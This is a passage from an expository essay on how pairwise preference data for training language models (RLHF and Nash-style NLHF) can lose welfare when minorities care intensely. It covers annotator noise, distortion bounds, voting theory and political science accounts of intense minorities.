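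The running example could easily be a case of this kind. If A is B with a mildly amusing joke added, the sixty have only the joke to judge, and they might choose A nine times out of ten. A would then win about 54% of comparisons, although nobody's utilities have changed.

### Noise that looks like indifference

An inconsistent annotator may also care a lot and judge badly. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, write the chance of choosing A as

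σ((r(A) − r(B)) / q),

where q measures the noise in people's choices and can vary between prompts. Doubling both the difference in reward and the noise leaves every probability the same, so choices alone reveal only the ratio. Ratings of how strong each preference is can help to separate the two, but only with several suitable comparisons for the same prompt. Most prompts in their training data had just one pair of responses.

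The same ambiguity arises if noise varies between groups. Suppose the forty find the responses confusing, so their noise is nine times that of the sixty. The forty would lose influence because they judged less reliably. They would choose B only 62% of the time, despite their much stronger preference, and A would win 52% of comparisons.

Noise that affects everyone equally does less damage. If a fifth of all labels at β = 5 were coin tosses, A's win rate would move from 38% to 40%, and B would still win. The harm from unreliable labels therefore depends mainly on whether they are spread evenly across people with different views.

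Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, present evidence that people's ratings are not always consistent. They examined two datasets in which people rated material on a 100-point scale: PRISM, which covers responses from language models, and PluriHarms, which covers the harmfulness of prompts. They compared each person's ratings of very similar items and counted a difference of at least 15 points as inconsistent. By this measure, 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

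Some of the differences were extreme. One person scored the same exchange of greetings, "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 for harm, and a reworded version at 0.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 inconsistent cases in PRISM where the prompt and response were identical. They judged that the annotator had no real opinion in 25 cases, and in 14 had made up a preference on the spot, depending on what came to mind. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled view. These proportions describe only cases already identified as inconsistent, and the classification relies on the researchers' reading of the content.

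One reply is that a model of noisy choice predicts inconsistency. In such a model, someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, which training can use. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many preferences that people form on the spot, but not when people have no preference or when their answers depend on irrelevant wording. Having no preference is less of a problem for pairwise comparisons than for ratings. Someone with no opinion about two greetings should not influence which one wins, and random choices have no influence on average.

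Noise is harder to dismiss when the noisier annotators also give different ratings. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the least consistent annotators changed whether the majority judged the prompt harmful. Inattention does not seem to be the whole explanation, because the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks. Part of the gap may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary. People who see less harm in a prompt may also care less about how they rate it, in which case their inconsistency would be a sign of low intensity. The ratings are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

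*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people moved through the text while comparing responses. Annotators who disagreed were more likely to go back and forth between the two responses at least twice, which the study interprets as indecision, while those who agreed were more likely to reread. Like response times, this hesitation could help distinguish a careful person facing a close choice from a careless one.

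### Do people repeat their strong preferences more often?

If consistency reflects intensity, people should repeat a choice more often when they say they feel strongly about it. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this. Participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, so they were judging for themselves rather than for an imagined user. They also said whether the better answer was "slightly" or "much" better. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

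The raters chose the same side again in 34 of the 46 cases they had first called "much better", or 74%, and in 17 of the 29 they had called "slightly better", or 59%. The 15-point difference is in the expected direction, but with so few cases its standard error is about 11 points, so it could be due to chance.

The contrast in the results is also much weaker than in the running example. At β = 5, the sixty would repeat their choice 53% of the time and the forty 98% of the time. In the test, people repeated even a "much better" choice only about three quarters of the time. Participants may have used "much better" for differences smaller than 0.9, or their choices may have contained noise unrelated to intensity.

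The researchers responded by training and testing their reward model only on the "much better" pairs, which is a crude way of counting intensity. If the people in the running example described their preferences accurately, this filter would drop the labels from the sixty and leave B as the unanimous choice, while in the twin example it would leave A.

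## How much welfare comparison data can lose

In the running example, when everyone reliably chooses what they prefer, the majority's response has a total utility of 64 and the minority's has 94. The better response is worth about 1.47 times what the vote delivers. The *distortion* of a method is the largest value this ratio can take across all possible populations:

distortion = worst case of (best achievable average utility) / (average utility the method delivers).

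A method with a distortion of 1 always selects the best response, while one with a distortion of 5 can deliver as little as a fifth of the highest achievable average welfare. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion for elections in 2006. Gölz and colleagues later adapted it to model training. They assume unlimited comparisons, so collecting more of the same data would not reduce the losses they find.

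### When choices are perfectly consistent

Even with only two responses to compare, a majority vote can choose the one with far less total value. Suppose 60 of 100 people value A at 0.1 and B at 0, while the other 40 value A at 0 and B at 1. A wins the vote with a total value of 6, against 40 for B. If the 60 value A at only 0.001, they still vote for it, but B's total is about 667 times A's, and this ratio grows without limit as the value they place on A approaches zero.

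Choosing between two responses by coin toss gives, on average, at least half the total welfare of the better response. Its distortion is therefore only 2, even though the coin ignores everyone's votes. Distortion measures the worst case, so a method can score well on it while making poor use of ordinary data. The coin's guarantee also weakens with more options, because a random choice among a thousand responses may give only a thousandth of the best total on average.

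Voting theorists usually rule out the most extreme cases by assuming that each person's utilities add up to 1. With two options, this limits the distortion of majority voting to 3. In the worst case, just over half of the population is almost indifferent, with utilities near 0.5 for both options, and the rest value the winner at 0 and the loser at 1. The average utility is then about 0.25 for the winner and 0.75 for the loser.

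With more options, the assumption no longer helps. Suppose three groups of equal size have different favourites, X, Y and Z. Everyone values their favourite at 0.99, a fourth option, W, at 0.01, and the other two at 0. W beats each of X, Y and Z by two groups to one, so it is the Condorcet winner. It is also the Borda winner, with a score of 0.67 against 0.44 for each of the others. Yet W has an average utility of 0.01, while the others have 0.33. The ratio of their utility to W's grows without limit as the 0.01 is lowered towards 0. Gölz and colleagues cite the general result that Borda and all Condorcet-consistent rules, meaning those that always choose a Condorcet winner when one exists, have infinite distortion in this classical setting.

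Plurality voting, which picks the most common first choice, has the best guarantee of any rule that doesn't use chance. With m options, a person's favourite is worth at least 1/m to them, and at least one person in m shares the most common favourite. The winner's average utility is therefore at least 1/m², and the distortion is at most m². Even for rules that use chance, distortion grows at least as fast as the square root of m. These guarantees are of little use for a language model, which has a practically unlimited number of possible responses.

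Some researchers avoid these results by assuming that people and options are points in a space, and that an option's utility to a person falls with its distance from them. Many common voting rules then lose at most a constant factor, however many options there are. But this assumption excludes the running example. If utility is 1 minus distance, each of the sixty is at distance 0 from A and 0.1 from B, so A and B are at most 0.1 apart. Each of the forty is at distance 0 from B, so they are at most 0.1 from A and would have to value it at 0.9 or more, but they value it at 0.1. The assumption works well when people disagree because they hold different positions, as on a political spectrum, but not when one group barely notices a difference that another finds intolerable.

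### From win rates to average utility

Gölz and colleagues let utilities take any value between 0 and 1. They instead assume that each person chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula with choice consistency β, so win rates carry some information about preference intensity. Their guarantees depend on β but not on the number of responses.

Their main tool is a lemma that connects win rates to average utilities. The logistic curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4. A straight line from its midpoint to its value at β has the lower slope

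s = (σ(β) − 1/2) / β.

Take one person with utilities u(x) and u(y). If they prefer x, the curve lies below the steep line, so their chance of choosing x exceeds one half by at most (β/4)(u(x) − u(y)). If they prefer y, the curve lies below the shallow line, and the steep slope is replaced by s. Since s is never more than 1/4 and utilities are never negative, one bound covers both cases:

chance of choosing x − 1/2 ≤ β × (u(x)/4 − s × u(y)).

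The right-hand side contains no curve, so averaging it over the whole population gives

win rate of x over y − 1/2 ≤ β × (U(x)/4 − s × U(y)),

where U is average utility. A response with a very low average therefore cannot beat one with a very high average.

The guarantee for NLHF follows in a few lines. Let π be the policy that NLHF reaches and π* the policy with the highest average utility. No policy beats π, so its win rate against π* is at least one half. The lemma then gives

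0 ≤ U(π)/4 − s × U(π*), and so U(π*)/U(π) ≤ 1/(4s) = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

The last expression is about β/2 when β is large. At β = 10 it is about 5, because the steep slope is about five times the shallow one.

The proof works as long as π* is one of the policies that π competes against, so it still holds when training must stay close to the reference policy. In that case, π* is the best policy among those that move no further from the reference policy than π does. When the penalty for moving away is heavy, the guarantee is weaker than it looks, because π is compared only with policies that also stay very close to the reference policy, and all of them may be poor.

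### The worst case is an intense minority

No method can improve on this guarantee if each person provides only one comparison. Gölz and colleagues prove this by constructing a population whose comparisons give no information about which response is best.

Let β be 10, and suppose there are many possible responses. For 4.8% of people, response B has a utility of 1 and every other response has 0. For the remaining 95.2%, B has a utility of 0 and every other response has 0.01. Someone in the small group almost always chooses B, which is 50 percentage points more often than chance. Someone in the large group chooses B 47.5% of the time, or 2.5 points less often than chance. The large group is twenty times the size of the small one, so the two effects cancel and B wins half its comparisons. The other responses also tie with each other, because nobody prefers one to another.

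B's average utility is 0.048, about five times the 0.0095 of every other response. The factor of five arises because the logistic curve flattens. Each person in the small group has a hundred times as much at stake as each person in the large group, but only twenty times as much influence on the win rate.

In every comparison in this dataset, each response is equally likely to win. The data would look the same if the small group favoured a different response, so a method can only guess which one the group favours. With ten responses, a random guess gives an average utility of 0.013, and the best response gives 3.6 times as much. This ratio rises to 4.8 with a hundred responses and approaches 5 as the number of responses grows.

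If the large group values the other responses at 0.011 instead of 0.01, the tie becomes a narrow loss for B, whose win rate against each of them falls to 49.8%. B is then the Condorcet loser, and NLHF without a penalty gives it zero probability, although its average utility is still about 4.5 times that of any other response. RLHF without a penalty does the same, because B also has the lowest Borda score. With the usual penalty, such a narrow loss would have little effect under either method, and the trained model would produce B about as often as the reference policy did.

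Several comparisons from each person could help identify B, since the people who choose it choose it every time. But the same lower bound holds for any rule that gives a Condorcet loser at most an equal share of the probability, which includes Borda and maximal lotteries.

### How RLHF compares

RLHF has weaker guarantees than NLHF. Without a penalty, it selects the Borda winner, which may not beat the best response in a direct comparison. Gölz and colleagues therefore apply the lemma twice, first to compare the Borda winner with the pool of responses that annotators see and then to compare that pool with the best response. Applying it twice squares the bound. They also construct populations in which RLHF does worse than NLHF can, so the true distortion of RLHF lies between the two figures in the last column.

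| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 0 over one worth 1 | Distortion of NLHF | Distortion of RLHF, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.12 to 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 3.1 to 5.5 |
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 5.0 | 8.0 to 25 |
| 50 | practically zero | 25 | 47 to 625 |

Gölz and colleagues suggest the second row as a realistic case and call 2.34 a "quite reasonable" worst-case guarantee. NLHF can still lose more than half of the achievable average welfare under that guarantee.

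The gap widens once training has to stay close to a reference policy. In another construction, the distortion of RLHF grows exponentially with β. There are three responses and two types of people:

| At β = 10 | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 person in 2,200 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Everyone else | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.1 | 0.00045 | 0.9995 |

C is by far the best response, but the reference policy almost never produces it. It produces A and B about equally often. The limit on how far the policy may move allows any split between A and B but keeps C's probability negligible. The choice is therefore effectively between A and B, and A is about 220 times better on average.

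People choose A over B in 73% of comparisons, so NLHF would favour A. But suppose that more than 99.9% of the responses annotators see are C. The scores of A and B then depend almost entirely on how often each beats C. Both nearly always lose, but B wins 0.050% of the time, because of its few devoted supporters, and A wins 0.035%. The reward model therefore gives B the higher score, and RLHF moves nearly all the probability to B. A single score per response cannot match all three win rates, and the fitted scores are inaccurate for A against B, the only pair that matters here, because annotators rarely compare the two.

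This time the intense minority wins, at everyone else's expense. RLHF's errors do not always favour the majority.

The example depends on an extreme mismatch between the responses that annotators compare and those that the model produces. In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues showed in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. They studied a version of RLHF that caps the reward scores. In a representative case, its distortion grows roughly as β × M, where M measures, on a logarithmic scale, how far the frequencies of responses in the comparisons can differ from their frequencies in the model's output. If the frequencies match, the distortion is at most a constant times β, which is as good as NLHF's up to that constant. A developer who collects comparisons of the model's own responses keeps M small, while one who reuses comparisons of other models'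 responses may not. The exponential result is therefore more a reason to choose carefully which responses annotators compare than to abandon RLHF.

RLHF can also go wrong when the two responses in each pair are not drawn independently. Gölz and colleagues describe a chain of responses for three equal groups. The first response is worth 0.333 to everyone. To make each later response, they take all the utility from a group that has the most and give each of the other two slightly less than half of it. At β = 5, the second response is worth 0, 0.488 and 0.488, and beats the first in 51% of comparisons. The third is worth 0.214, 0 and 0.702, and beats the second. At every step, two groups gain less in total than the third group loses, so average utility keeps falling and approaches zero. If annotators mostly compare neighbours in the chain, the reward rises along it and RLHF selects the last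 response. Its distortion then has no limit, even for a fixed β. NLHF keeps its usual guarantee because it uses every pair's win rate, however rarely annotators see that pair.

The same problem could affect rankings of AI models. On the public website Chatbot Arena, users compare responses from two anonymous models, and the site fits Bradley–Terry scores to the results. The site shows new and highly ranked models more often, so the pairs are not independent. Gölz and colleagues warn that the top model could in theory be much less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one, though they do not show that this has happened.

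### Changing the method leaves the limit in place

Replacing NLHF with RLHF when a minority's strong preference disappears in training does not remove the worst case, even though NLHF explicitly follows the majority. With one comparison per person, the bound of about β/2 applies to every possible method because the data lack the information needed to do better. NLHF already achieves the best worst-case guarantee that these data allow.

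That ranking of methods may not hold for a particular population. In the earlier example where 15 people in a hundred preferred B, comparisons with C caused RLHF to choose the better response, while NLHF did not. In the three-response construction above, comparisons with C caused RLHF to choose a worse response. A developer who does not know people's utilities cannot tell which case applies. The theorems support using NLHF to protect against the worst case, but they do not imply that it gives higher welfare on typical prompts.

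The theorems do not show how often populations like the worst case occur. Gölz and colleagues chose the utilities to make the ratio as large as possible and did not measure anyone's preferences. They also analyse one prompt at a time and assume that the model can learn the ideal response to each. In real models, training on one prompt affects responses to others, which could reduce the loss or spread it.

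### What a ratio of averages leaves out

The size of the distortion also depends on where the utility scale starts. In the tied population at β = 10, the large group gets almost nothing from any response. If they instead value B at 0.9 and every other response at 0.91, the gap is still 0.01, so they make the same choices and B still ties with every other response. But B's average utility is now 0.905 and the others' is 0.867, so the ratio between them falls from 5 to 1.04. The difference between the averages is 0.038 in both versions, and the small group loses just as much when the model does not produce B.

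A high distortion can therefore correspond to a small absolute loss. At β = 10, NLHF's absolute loss is largest, about 0.32 on the scale from 0 to 1, when roughly 45% of people lose a full point and the other 55% gain about 0.24. That population is closer to the running example, where the majority's choice loses 0.30, than to one where a tiny minority has everything at stake.

A severe loss for a small group can also occur alongside a low distortion. In the version with a ratio of 1.04, a method that never produces B delivers 96% of the achievable average, while 4.8% of people get nothing. This kind of loss can occur even when the distortion is a perfect 1. If one response is worth 1 to 90% of people and 0 to the rest, and another is worth 0.89 to everybody, a method that maximizes the average must choose the first.

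Halpern and colleagues describe two responses with the same average utility. The first gives everyone a utility of 2, and the second gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. A rule that multiplies utilities instead of adding them would rank the first higher. They cite results showing that one comparison per person is not enough to determine which response such a rule should select, because a tie can come from either an indifferent population or one evenly split between strong opposing views.

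Gölz and colleagues consider a high average necessary but not sufficient when people differ, and they leave open how to measure fairness. One extension is to require the same guarantee within each group as well as overall. Brodkey and colleagues study whether a single policy can meet the optimal bound for several groups at once. The groups are chosen in advance and may overlap, as age groups and language groups do. Training a separate policy for every combination of memberships would avoid the overlap, but K groups can produce up to 2^K combinations, so ten groups could require 1,024 policies, each trained on only a small part of the data.

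## When the majority's choice is also best overall

The populations that produce the highest distortion may be unusual. Other disagreements may look more like the twin of the running example, where the majority also had more at stake. How often majority aggregation lowers total welfare depends on whether people in the minority tend to care the most.

### How much more the minority has to care

Suppose a share m of people prefer A and the rest prefer B. Let v(A) be the average amount by which A's supporters prefer it, and v(B) the same average for B's supporters. As Krishna and Morgan (2012), in *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, point out, A gives higher total welfare whenever m × v(A) is greater than (1 − m) × v(B). If A's supporters are the majority, their choice therefore lowers total welfare only if

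v(B) / v(A) > m / (1 − m).

The minority's average intensity has to exceed the majority's by more than the ratio of their sizes.

| Split | How many times as much the minority must care | Majority's average gain if each member of the minority loses 1 | Upper limit on the loss in average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | more than 1.04 | below 0.96 | 0.49 |
| 60–40 | more than 1.5 | below 0.67 | 0.40 |
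| 90–10 | more than 9 | below 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 99–1 | more than 99 | below 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last two columns assume that utilities run from 0 to 1, so nobody can lose more than 1. One person in a hundred can outweigh the other 99 only if those 99 gain about 0.01 or less each. Even then, average utility falls by less than 0.01.

Majorities may still be wrong about small groups fairly often. On a scale that covers every prompt, where 1 is the difference between sound and fatal medical advice, a mild preference for one wording over another might be 0.0001. A minority's preference can then easily be 99 times as strong as the majority's.

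Each person's preference can be written as a number for how strongly they prefer A to B, negative if they prefer B. A majority vote picks A when the median is positive, while A gives more total welfare when the mean is positive, so the majority's choice is also best overall when the two have the same sign. In the running example, the median is +0.1 and the mean is −0.30, because many people gain a little from A and fewer people lose a lot. If the numbers formed a symmetrical bell curve, the median and the mean would be equal.

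Knowing how good one option is isn't enough to tell from a vote whether the other is better. Manski (2024), in *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, considers a planner who knows the average utility of the current policy but not that of a proposed replacement. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1, the current policy is worth 0.8 to everyone, and 60% of people vote for the replacement. Those 60% must value the replacement between 0.8 and 1, and the other 40% between 0 and 0.8. Its average utility therefore lies between 0.48 and 0.92, so it could be better or worse than the current policy. Manski proves that this range always includes the current policy's average.

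The planner can still limit the possible regret by keeping the current policy, which forgoes at most 0.12, whereas switching could lose 0.32. In general, this reasoning favours switching only if the share of votes for the replacement exceeds the current policy's average utility. Sixty per cent isn't enough when the current policy is worth 0.8, but would be if it were worth 0.3. The usual threshold of one half is right when the current policy is worth 0.5. A developer could apply the same rule when deciding whether to replace a model's usual answer, but would first need a cardinal estimate of how good that answer is.

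### If intensity has nothing to do with sides

The case for majority rule is simplest when everyone cares equally. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock give the arithmetic in *The Structure of the Models*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent*. If 51 people would each gain $100 from a measure and 49 would each lose $100, the majority's gain of $5,100 exceeds the minority's loss of $4,900.

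The majority's choice can be best overall even when people don't care equally. If strong feelings are just as common on both sides, the two sides' average intensities will be almost equal in a large population. The majority has the higher total intensity whenever its average is at least as high as the minority's. Chance matters more in a small panel. If three people's intensities are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a two-to-one majority has the higher total five times out of six.

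The political scientist Douglas Rae defended majority rule from the position of someone who must choose a committee's voting rule before knowing what the committee will vote on. Taylor (1969) proved Rae's result in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*. The result covers all rules that pass a motion if at least k of n members support it. If members vote independently and nobody knows their own future preferences, simple majority rule gives a typical member the lowest chance, among these rules, of supporting a motion that fails or opposing one that passes.

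In a committee of five where each member is equally likely to support or oppose any motion, a member gets their way 69% of the time under majority rule. If a motion needs four votes to pass, the figure falls to 62.5%, and if it needs all five, to 53%. Majority rule does best because it satisfies the larger side on every vote, so the average number of satisfied members is as high as possible.

The Rae–Taylor theorem is about how often people get their way and doesn't account for how much each decision matters to them. Someone could win sixty trivial votes and lose forty vital ones. Later work relaxed the assumption of independence, but only for cases where every win or loss is worth the same amount.

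Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, allow intensity to vary. In their model, people don't know in advance which of two options they will prefer or how strongly, and everyone's prospects are the same. Schmitz and Tröger look for rules that treat everyone alike and never give anyone a reason to vote dishonestly. Such a rule can use only the number of people on each side, because people could gain by exaggerating if it took account of intensity. Majority rule is the best of these rules for everyone if people's utilities are independent, or if they are positively correlated in such a way that one person's strong preference for an option makes strong preferences for it more likely among others.

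Majority rule can stop being the best rule if minorities tend to care more. Suppose that, whatever the split, members of the minority care three times as much on average as members of the majority. The majority's choice then gives higher total welfare only when the majority exceeds 75%. A rule can't let the smaller side win, because people would respond by voting against the option they wanted. The best remaining rule is to follow majorities above 75% and otherwise toss a coin. Schmitz and Tröger call this a weak majority rule.

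### Evidence from simulated elections

Researchers have built artificial elections from survey data to test how often Condorcet winners maximize total utility. In *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015) used the Politbarometer, a roughly monthly German survey in which people rate politicians on a numerical scale. They treated the ratings as utilities and created 126,637 three-candidate elections from surveys between 1977 and 2008.

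Rules that always elect a Condorcet winner chose the candidate with the highest total rating in about 95% of these elections. The Borda count did so in 95.4%, plurality voting in 90%, and electing a randomly chosen voter's favourite in 52%. If preferences over model responses resembled those over German politicians, both Nash training and a Borda-like reward model would choose the best of three responses about 95% of the time, and it would make little difference which one a developer used.

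American surveys gave similar results. In *The relative efficiency of approval and Condorcet voting procedures*, Merrill and Tideman (1991) used ratings of presidential candidates from 1972 to 1984. Condorcet winners were worth nearly the same to the average voter as the winners under approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Plurality winners were worth significantly less.

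*Condorcet meets Bentham* (Pivato, 2015) also offers theoretical support, giving a condition that guarantees that a Condorcet winner exists and maximizes total utility. Large populations will very probably meet this condition if certain plausible random processes generate people's utilities. Other models of random utilities favour Borda. According to *Optimal Voting* (2026), Borda maximizes total welfare in large electorates if all utilities are independent and uniformly distributed. Green-Armytage and colleagues consider that kind of model unrealistic, partly because it implies that almost every large election will be nearly tied.

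Pivato calls agreement between majority voting and total welfare "a mild assumption". Manski is more cautious, because the two have no informative connection without some restriction on people's utilities. The surveys support Pivato for politicians, but there are reasons to doubt that the result carries over to model responses. A politician stands for many policies, so a voter's strong feelings about one policy may offset those about another. A single answer to a single prompt allows less of this averaging. The survey scale also has a highest and a lowest rating, which limits how much people's recorded preferences can differ in strength. Green-Armytage and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how comparable the ratings are between people.

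The correlation between intensity and minority status therefore probably depends on the subject. Many people have some preference about the length or tone of an everyday answer, and those in the minority have no obvious reason to care more. But most annotators have little at stake in an answer about a rare disability or a small religion, while the few people it describes may have a lot. Buchanan and Tullock make a similar distinction in politics between general measures, where random variation in intensity may do little harm, and the more common measures that greatly help or hurt an identifiable group.

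### When the same people keep losing

Losing on one prompt may not matter much to someone who gets their preferred response on the next. Suppose a model answers 100 prompts, each of which splits people 60 to 40. The table compares always giving the majority's response with always giving the minority's.

| | The losers change, and everyone loses 40 times | The same forty people always lose |
|---|---|---|
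| Everyone has 0.5 at stake | Everyone gains 10 | The sixty gain 50 each; the forty lose 50 each |
| The stakes in the running example | Everyone loses 30 | The sixty gain 10 each; the forty lose 90 each |

When everyone has the same amount at stake, majority rule benefits all of them if they take turns being in the minority. But with the running example's unequal stakes, each person wins 60 times, for a total gain of 6, and loses 40 times, for a total loss of 36. Taking turns spreads the losses more equally but doesn't reduce the total.

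Buchanan and Tullock set three conditions for someone to accept simple majority rule in the expectation that gains and losses will balance. The person must face enough decisions of roughly equal intensity for the gains and losses to cancel out. They must also not expect to be in the minority more often than average. The third condition, which Buchanan and Tullock consider the most restrictive, is that these decisions can somehow be separated from those where intensities differ.

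The second condition fails when there is a persistent minority. *Beyond Proportional Individual Guarantees for Binary Perpetual Voting* (2024) gives the example of a body of 100 representatives in which the same 51 support almost every decision and the other 49 object. If everyone cares equally, majority rule still maximizes total welfare, even though 49 people hardly ever get what they want. Letting a randomly chosen representative make each decision would give the 49 their way about half the time and reduce total welfare only slightly.

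Someone who loses every pairwise contest between a set of responses must rank them in exactly the opposite order to the majority. That person's ranking has no cycles, so the majority's preferences have none either. There must then be a Condorcet winner, so this person never gets the random mixing that a Nash policy uses in a cycle.

Voting theorists have designed rules for repeated decisions that take past losses into account. *Perpetual Voting* (2021) uses the example of colleagues scheduling a regular meeting, where the same person shouldn't always have to compromise. One of its requirements, bounded dry spells, limits how long any voter can go without a satisfying outcome. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) sets the stronger goal that a group with a given percentage of the voters should control the same percentage of the decisions.

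Neither goal takes intensity into account. A group with 10% of the voters could win 10% of decisions, all on matters it hardly cares about, and still lose the ones that affect it most. These rules also need a record of who lost before. The training objectives for RLHF and NLHF include no such record, so a group's thousandth loss counts the same as its first.

### How strong preferences reach politicians

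Unlike a simple count of opinions, real elections partly reflect how strongly people hold their preferences. The constitutional scholar John Hart Ely, whom Manski quotes, called democracy "a sort of applied utilitarianism" in 1977, partly because people who care less about an outcome are less likely to vote or to try to persuade others.

Krishna and Morgan show how turnout could do this work. In their model, voting takes time and effort, and the cost varies from person to person. Someone votes only if

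cost of voting < v × chance that the vote decides the outcome,

where v is how much they prefer their candidate. If costs are spread evenly, doubling v doubles the chance that someone votes. In the running example, the sixty would have a combined weight of 60 × 0.1 = 6 and the forty a combined weight of 40 × 0.9 = 36. These are the same totals that decide which option is better for welfare.

Supporters of the side that is behind are more likely to cast the deciding vote, which narrows the gap but can't reverse it. If A were expected to win, a vote for B would be more likely to decide the election. B's supporters would then have both the larger combined stake and the stronger incentive to vote, so B would be ahead after all. Krishna and Morgan conclude that in a large election, if a 10% minority care more than nine times as much as the other 90%, enough of the minority will vote for their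 side to win.

The result depends on the difficulty of voting being unrelated to preferences. If the people with the most at stake also find it hardest to get time off work or reach a polling station, turnout will understate how much they care. The published version, *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* (2015), gives conditions under which a large election is certain to select the option with higher welfare, and shows that it can fail to without them. A single voter's chance of deciding a large election is also too small to fully explain why millions of people vote.

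Legislators can also express intensity by trading votes. Buchanan and Tullock argue that people who face a series of decisions will give up their vote on something they care little about in return for support on something they care about more. Suppose three legislators vote on two proposals. The first legislator would gain 0.9 from proposal P and lose 0.1 from proposal Q. The second would lose 0.1 from P and gain 0.9 from Q, and the third would lose 0.1 from each. Without a trade, both proposals fail by two votes to one. If the first two legislators agree to support each other's proposal, both pass, and total welfare rises by 1.4.

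The third legislator has no say in the trade. If each proposal lowered that person's welfare by 0.9 instead of 0.1, the trade would still go ahead, but total welfare would fall by 0.2. Vote trading lets some strong preferences count, but it can harm people outside the deal. Storable votes, which people can save for the decisions they care about most, are a more formal way to do something similar.

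Candidates can also side with a minority to win its votes. *A Theory of Intensity, Electoral Competition, and Costly Political Action* (Hill, 2022) models two candidates and three voters. Two voters want one policy and the third wants another. Each voter's preference has a value of 1 if they care a little and above 2 if they care a lot, so one intense voter can outweigh two who care only a little. The candidates know what each voter wants but not how strongly. Before the election, voters can show how much they care by spending money or time, such as by donating, protesting or volunteering.

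In one equilibrium of the model, only an intense minority voter takes costly action. In another, intense voters on both sides do, and in a third, only some members of the majority join in. In all three, candidates side with the minority when it cares enough relative to the majority. Hill finds that siding with the minority can raise total welfare even after subtracting the cost of the actions, although some people end up worse off.

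Hill's book *Frustrated Majorities* compares the theory with American politics, including the debate over embryonic stem cell research. Its evidence includes surveys of how strongly people hold their views, which problems they consider most important, and what actions they take that require time or money. Reviewers thought the evidence supported the theory but questioned how far the theory applies. Candidates often misjudge what voters want, sometimes because they hear mostly from people who already agree with them. An email and a large donation are hard to compare as measures of intensity, and some people don't have the time or money to show how strongly they feel. Minorities can also win because of how electoral districts and other institutions work. Hill replied that candidates in the model would sometimes side with an intense minority even if they knew everyone's views and intensities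 exactly. He also said he doesn't necessarily consider frustrated majorities a good thing.

### What paid annotators can do

Most of these channels are missing when paid annotators label the comparisons they receive.

| In politics | In paid annotation |
|---|---|
| People who care more are more likely to vote | Annotators label what they receive, and their pay gives them a reason to finish whether or not they care |
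| Legislators trade votes across issues | Annotators usually work separately and have no one to trade with |
| Campaigners take costly action to influence candidates | A label has no place for costly action, and no candidate needs the annotator's vote |

Paid annotation is closest to compulsory voting, and Krishna and Morgan confirm that majority rule doesn't generally maximize total welfare when voting is compulsory. Annotators may be free to skip a comparison or leave the job, but pay and working conditions probably influence that decision more than a response's effect on users does. Many of the people with the most at stake aren't annotators, so they have no vote to withhold or trade.

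User feedback is closer to voluntary voting because users choose whether to click a thumbs-down button, and a very bad answer may make them more likely to do so. But clicking takes almost no effort, so it separates strong feelings from weak ones less well than an action that took more effort would. Frequent users also have more chances to click than people who gave up on the model after a bad experience.

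A group can pressure a developer through complaints, the press or the courts. The developer may then change its instructions to annotators or filter certain responses. This resembles Hill's account of politics and likewise favors groups that can afford to campaign, but the pressure acts outside the comparisons and the training objective.

Comparisons can still give some information about intensity, because people may choose less consistently when they hardly care. Developers could also ask annotators directly how much a difference matters. Schmitz and Tröger's argument that people would exaggerate applies to those who want a particular outcome. A contractor with no stake in the answer has less reason to exaggerate, but can only estimate how much the difference matters to somebody else.

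## Whether stronger preferences should count for more

A developer who knew exactly how much each annotator cared would still have to decide whether to use that information. Political theorists and economists have long disagreed about whether stronger preferences should carry more weight in collective decisions, and most of their arguments apply to labels as well as votes.

### The intense minority

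The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the problem its best-known statement in chapter 4 of *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956). He asked whether majority rule still makes sense when a minority wants its alternative much more passionately than the majority wants the other. James Madison, who helped draft the US Constitution, had wanted government to stop majorities from violating the natural rights of minorities. Dahl suggested that a modern Madison might want it to stop apathetic majorities from imposing their will on minorities that care intensely, as though intensity were a psychological version of natural rights.

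Dahl compared different distributions of preferences along a line from strong support for one policy to strong support for its rival. Majority rule causes little trouble if nearly everyone is on one side, or if people are divided but nobody minds much. If two large camps stand at opposite ends, no voting rule can satisfy both. Wikisum's *Dahl*, graduate students' notes on his book, gives the American Civil War as an example of this last case. The running example matches another of Dahl's distributions, with a majority just past the middle on one side and a minority at the far end of the other. Dahl thought that "probably no one would advocate" majority rule in every situation. Henry Mayo conceded in 1960 that letting a bare, lukewarm majority overrule passionate dissenters would offend common sense and fair play, but thought such a split would not arise except possibly with alienated or permanent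 minorities.

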